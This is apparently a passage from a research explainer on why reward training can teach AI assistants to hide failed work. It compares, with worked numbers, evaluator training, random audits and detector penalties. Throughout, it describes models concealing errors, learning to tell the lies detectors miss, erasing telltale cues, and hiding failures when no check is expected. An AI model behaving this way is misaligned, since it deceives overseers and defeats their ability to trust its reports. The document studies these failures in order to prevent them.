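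Instructions can also change what a model treats as true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this identity under ordinary questioning. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. The researchers conclude that the first instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini is mistaken rather than lying when it says "I am Qwen", and a lie detector is right not to flag the statement. A researcher who had labelled the statement a lie would count this as the detector's failure.

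Examples are easier to collect when researchers look for statements the model believes are false rather than for deceptive intent, because models state falsehoods for many reasons. Researchers still have to establish what the model believes when it makes the statement. Asking the model is often a good method, but it is unreliable for testing whether the model is lying.

Another option is to label examples from the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the reasoning contains an explicit plan to mislead someone, it is fairly safe to label the example deceptive. But the absence of such a plan doesn't show that the model was honest, and AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. A detector tested only on written plans might just be recognising the language of those plans.

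Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think the most informative evidence comes from changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. In the CUDA case, a researcher could tell the assistant in some runs that a script will test the installation afterwards, and in others that nobody will test it. If the assistant discards error messages equally often in both, it probably has a habit of writing tidy commands. If it discards them only when the failure would go unnoticed, the case for strategic deception is stronger. That result still wouldn't be conclusive, because the assistant could have learned to write fuller logs whenever a request mentions testing, without any belief about what the reader will think.

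## One worked case under three interventions

A single calculation with invented scores makes the three remedies easier to compare. It returns to the CUDA case, simplifying Lang and colleagues' model by leaving out the driver and increasing the penalty for concealment.

An assistant tries to install CUDA and fails. If it reports the error, the evaluator sees what happened and gives it −5. If it hides the error, the outcome is really worth −10, but the evaluator sees only a clean log. An assistant that attempted nothing would leave the same clean log. That outcome is worth 0, and it is the right choice when the installation would probably fail. An evaluator who thinks a clean log hides a failure with probability q therefore scores it

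q × (−10) + (1 − q) × 0 = −10q

Hiding the failure scores higher than reporting it whenever q is below 0.5. If q starts at 0.2, the clean log scores −2, which is 3 points more than the honest report, and under the Bradley–Terry rule the evaluator prefers it about 95% of the time.

### Three ways to remove the gain

Training can make evaluators more suspicious, as some inoculation studies found. At q = 0.6, a clean log scores −6, which is worse than the −5 for trying and failing openly, so the assistant no longer gains by concealing a failure. But an assistant that rightly attempted nothing also gets −6, so RLHF would teach it to attempt installations that will probably fail.

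No value of q avoids both problems. The evaluator should score doing nothing above an honest failure, which gets −5, and a hidden failure below it. But doing nothing and hiding a failure leave identical clean logs, so they must get the same score, and training can't help evaluators tell them apart. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem with real AI outputs. Nine raters couldn't reliably tell from a model's text whether it had read files one at a time, as it said it would, or all in one batch.

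Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this limit for programs that check answers in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Even with a complete record of the training, a developer who has only the checker's verdicts can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers. The record would be the same if some of the right and wrong answers were swapped, and a change that helps in one case does harm in the other. The developer might still succeed by luck, or by using information about the answers that the checker lacks.

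Changing the evidence gets around the limit. Suppose evaluators see the full log, including hidden errors, in a random share a of cases. A hidden failure then scores −10 in those cases and −2 in the rest:

−10a − 2(1 − a) = −2 − 8a

This falls below −5 once a exceeds 0.375. The assistant that attempted nothing benefits too, because the full log clears it of suspicion. At a = 0.4 its average score rises from −2 to −1.2.

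The threshold of 0.375 assumes that q stays at 0.2, but q may change as evaluators see more full logs. If the assistant stops hiding failures and evaluators come to trust every clean log, q falls to 0, and the developer needs full logs in more than half of cases to remove the assistant's incentive to hide failures. A developer who cuts back on checks because they no longer find hidden failures could lead the assistant to start hiding them again.

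The last option is to constrain the model with a penalty. A detector catches hidden failures at rate d, and the developer subtracts k points each time it does. Concealment scores worse than honest reporting when −2 − dk is below −5, so dk must exceed 3. If the detector also flags honest reports at rate f, they lose fk points on average and the condition becomes (d − f) × k > 3.

The detector needs information that isn't in the clean log, such as the commands the assistant ran or its internal activations. A detector that reads only the log will flag an assistant that did nothing wrong as often as one that hid a failure, and both will lose the same number of points. The penalty would then be no better than added suspicion.

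The table shows the average scores under each remedy. The penalty row assumes a penalty of 8 and a detector that has this extra information, catches half of hidden failures and wrongly flags 5% of honest work.

| | Hidden failure | Nothing attempted | Honest error report |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| No remedy (q = 0.2) | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| Suspicion raised to q = 0.6 | −6 | −6 | −5 |
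| Full log in 40% of cases | −5.2 | −1.2 | −5 |
| Penalty for detected concealment | −6 | −2.4 | −5.4 |

The full log and the penalty both put the three outcomes in the right order. Suspicion can't.

### When concealment leaves a trace

The case against evaluator training depends on the logs being identical. Suppose instead that a long gap between timestamps appears in 80% of logs that hide a failed attempt and in 10% of logs where the assistant attempted nothing. In the second group, a busy computer may have caused the gap.

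An evaluator who learns these rates and still starts from q = 0.2 will conclude that a log with a gap hides a failure about two times in three, and a log without one about 5% of the time. The scores are −6.7 and −0.5 respectively. Because training has improved discrimination, hidden failures now average −5.4 and concealment brings no advantage. The score for doing nothing improves from −2 to −1.1, which benefits honest work.

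An experiment on images suggests that people can learn visible cues like this. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson on the flaws in AI-generated images, such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows. Accuracy at telling real images from AI-generated ones rose 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4) from 72%. Most of the gain came from recognising real images as real, so the analysts didn't just become more suspicious. In several earlier studies, training had made people worse at recognising real images.

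Everyone in the experiment took the lesson, so practice may account for some of the gain. The images also couldn't adapt to what the analysts learned, whereas a model in training can.

In the installation example, a hidden failure with no gap scores −0.5, far better than an honest report. If the assistant learns during training to remove the gap, fewer hidden failures will have one. Once the share with a gap falls below about 73%, only slightly below the original 80%, concealment again scores better on average than an honest report. If the gap becomes as rare in hidden failures as it is when the assistant does nothing, hidden failures score −1.1 on average.

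That is better for the deceptive assistant than the −2 it got before anyone trained the evaluators, because they now treat the absence of a gap as reassuring. They can learn that the cue has stopped working, but then they again can't tell the two kinds of log apart, and the score returns to −2.

A penalty has the same problem if the model learns what the detector misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained small Llama models using simulated raters who preferred lies unless a detector caught them. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. At a fixed detection rate d, a lie scores 2 − 3d on average, so lying should outscore the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies.

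In the experiments, reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time even when the detector caught well over half of the lies in the original data. The average detection rate was misleading because the models learned to tell the particular lies that the detector missed. They were honest only with a detection rate above roughly 70–75% or a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, which learned from a fixed set of answers rather than the model's own attempts, held the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

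The condition dk > 3 is therefore reliable only if the detection rate d stays high enough during training. In the penalty row of the table, a fall in d from 50% to 40% makes concealment advantageous again.

### Comparing the remedies

| | Training evaluators | Changing the evidence | Constraining the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure addressed | Evaluators miss or misread something they can see | Good and bad work look the same | The model gains by misleading people |
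| What the developer must know beforehand | Which cues separate hidden failures from honest work | Which record settles the question, and whether the model can alter it | What counts as concealment, and how often the detector is right |
| Cost to honest outputs | Small if the cue is sound, but otherwise every clean log loses points | Little or no loss of score, though checks take time and money | False alarms lower honest scores |
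| Likely response of a model that keeps learning | Removes the cue | Hides failures where the record doesn't reach, or when it expects no check | Finds concealment that the detector misses |

For the original case, changing the evidence is the best single remedy because it addresses the cause of the mistake. Its advantage depends on the full log being accurate and the checks being unpredictable. If the assistant can recognise when evaluators will see everything, it can report errors in those cases and hide them in the rest. Raising *a* from 40% to 80% wouldn't fix this.

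The evidence also has to change the evaluator's mind. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the verdicts of an accurate lie-detection model reached an AUC of 0.76, while the model alone reached 0.90. They did much better than people who saw a poor model's verdicts, but lost some of the benefit by overruling good advice. If evaluators in the installation case overlook the error in a quarter of full logs, they need to see full logs in more than 50% of cases instead of 37.5%.

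### Combinations and their order

Combining evidence with a penalty can reduce how much of each is needed. Suppose evaluators see the full log in only a quarter of cases. Concealment scores −4, so the assistant still gains by concealing. If the developer also subtracts k points whenever the full log exposes a hidden failure, the score becomes −4 − 0.25k, and any penalty above 4 removes the gain. The full log shows what happened, so there are no false alarms, and an assistant that did nothing averages −1.5.

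With fewer checks, the required penalty grows quickly. If 5% of cases are checked, the penalty has to exceed 52, and the assistant has few examples to learn from about what the penalty is for.

Moya and colleagues tested a related combination. Their correction uses audits to find out whether accepted answers are right, and pushes the model away from the errors the audits find. It omits any part of the push that would change how the checker's acceptance rate moves over time, so a reduction in accepted errors becomes a gain in correct answers.

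In one experiment, a small language model had to replace digits according to rules, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint that got those two right and earlier digits wrong. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

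This is encouraging evidence that a developer needn't check everything. However, copying the hint was an easy way to pass, so the errors the audits found probably resembled the ones they missed. A coding assistant can hide a failure in many ways, and checking a quarter of its logs might not uncover them all.

Training evaluators to find the error in a long log can also support better evidence, and it is safer than training them to distrust clean logs. Extra suspicion would reduce the number of checks needed, since at q = 0.4 concealment stops benefiting the assistant once evaluators see the full log in about 17% of cases. But it would also penalize honest work more, because an assistant that did nothing would average −3.3 at that threshold, compared with −1.25 at the threshold for q = 0.2.

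These calculations suggest starting with the evidence, using random checks to measure how often failures occur despite clean logs. The developer can then judge whether there is a problem worth fixing, and use the results as reliable examples for training evaluators and testing a detector. Without these checks, the developer would have to guess which cues matter when training evaluators, and wouldn't know how many false alarms a penalty would cause.

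The next step is to penalise concealment that the checks confirm. Meanwhile, the developer can train evaluators to read the evidence, but should be careful about using a newly discovered cue to score outputs. If the timestamp gap affects the reward, training may remove the gap. That pressure is weaker if the developer uses the gap only to monitor the trained model. Cundy and Gleave similarly recommend keeping some monitoring separate from the detector used in training. Random checks have to continue throughout because they can reveal when a cue or detector has stopped working.

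Few studies test different kinds of remedy together. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, notes that most research evaluates prebunking, labels and other measures separately. Even experiments with several conditions often vary only one kind of remedy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) compared no intervention with four versions of a tool that warns people about manipulative AI conversations, and found no significant differences in missed manipulation or false alarms. In the trial that Guo and colleagues cite, inoculation worked only with an accuracy prompt, and both measures change the evaluator.

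The debate training experiments come closer to a combined test. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* weakened the AI judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. When the generator could answer the critic, training with this weaker judge reached almost the same accuracy as training with the stronger judge and no reply. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, the reply gave no advantage. More evidence can therefore partly make up for a weaker evaluator, at least on maths problems.

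In the same experiments, when there was no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors.

Cundy and Gleave also varied two remedies at once, the accuracy of the detector that alerted raters and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, the model ended up mostly honest if the drift penalty was strong and mostly deceptive otherwise. When it caught about 90%, the drift penalty mattered much less. A constraint on the model can therefore make up for imperfect detection, though this experiment used simulated raters and a starting model that was already fairly honest.

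Neither set of experiments trained human evaluators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that measures to protect users from manipulation may not be enough on their own, and that training models to be truthful can reward subtler deception. Those are good reasons to combine remedies, but they don't show which combination works best. Testing every combination of the three remedies would take eight versions of the same model, from one with no remedy to one with all of them, and several rounds of training to see which gains last.
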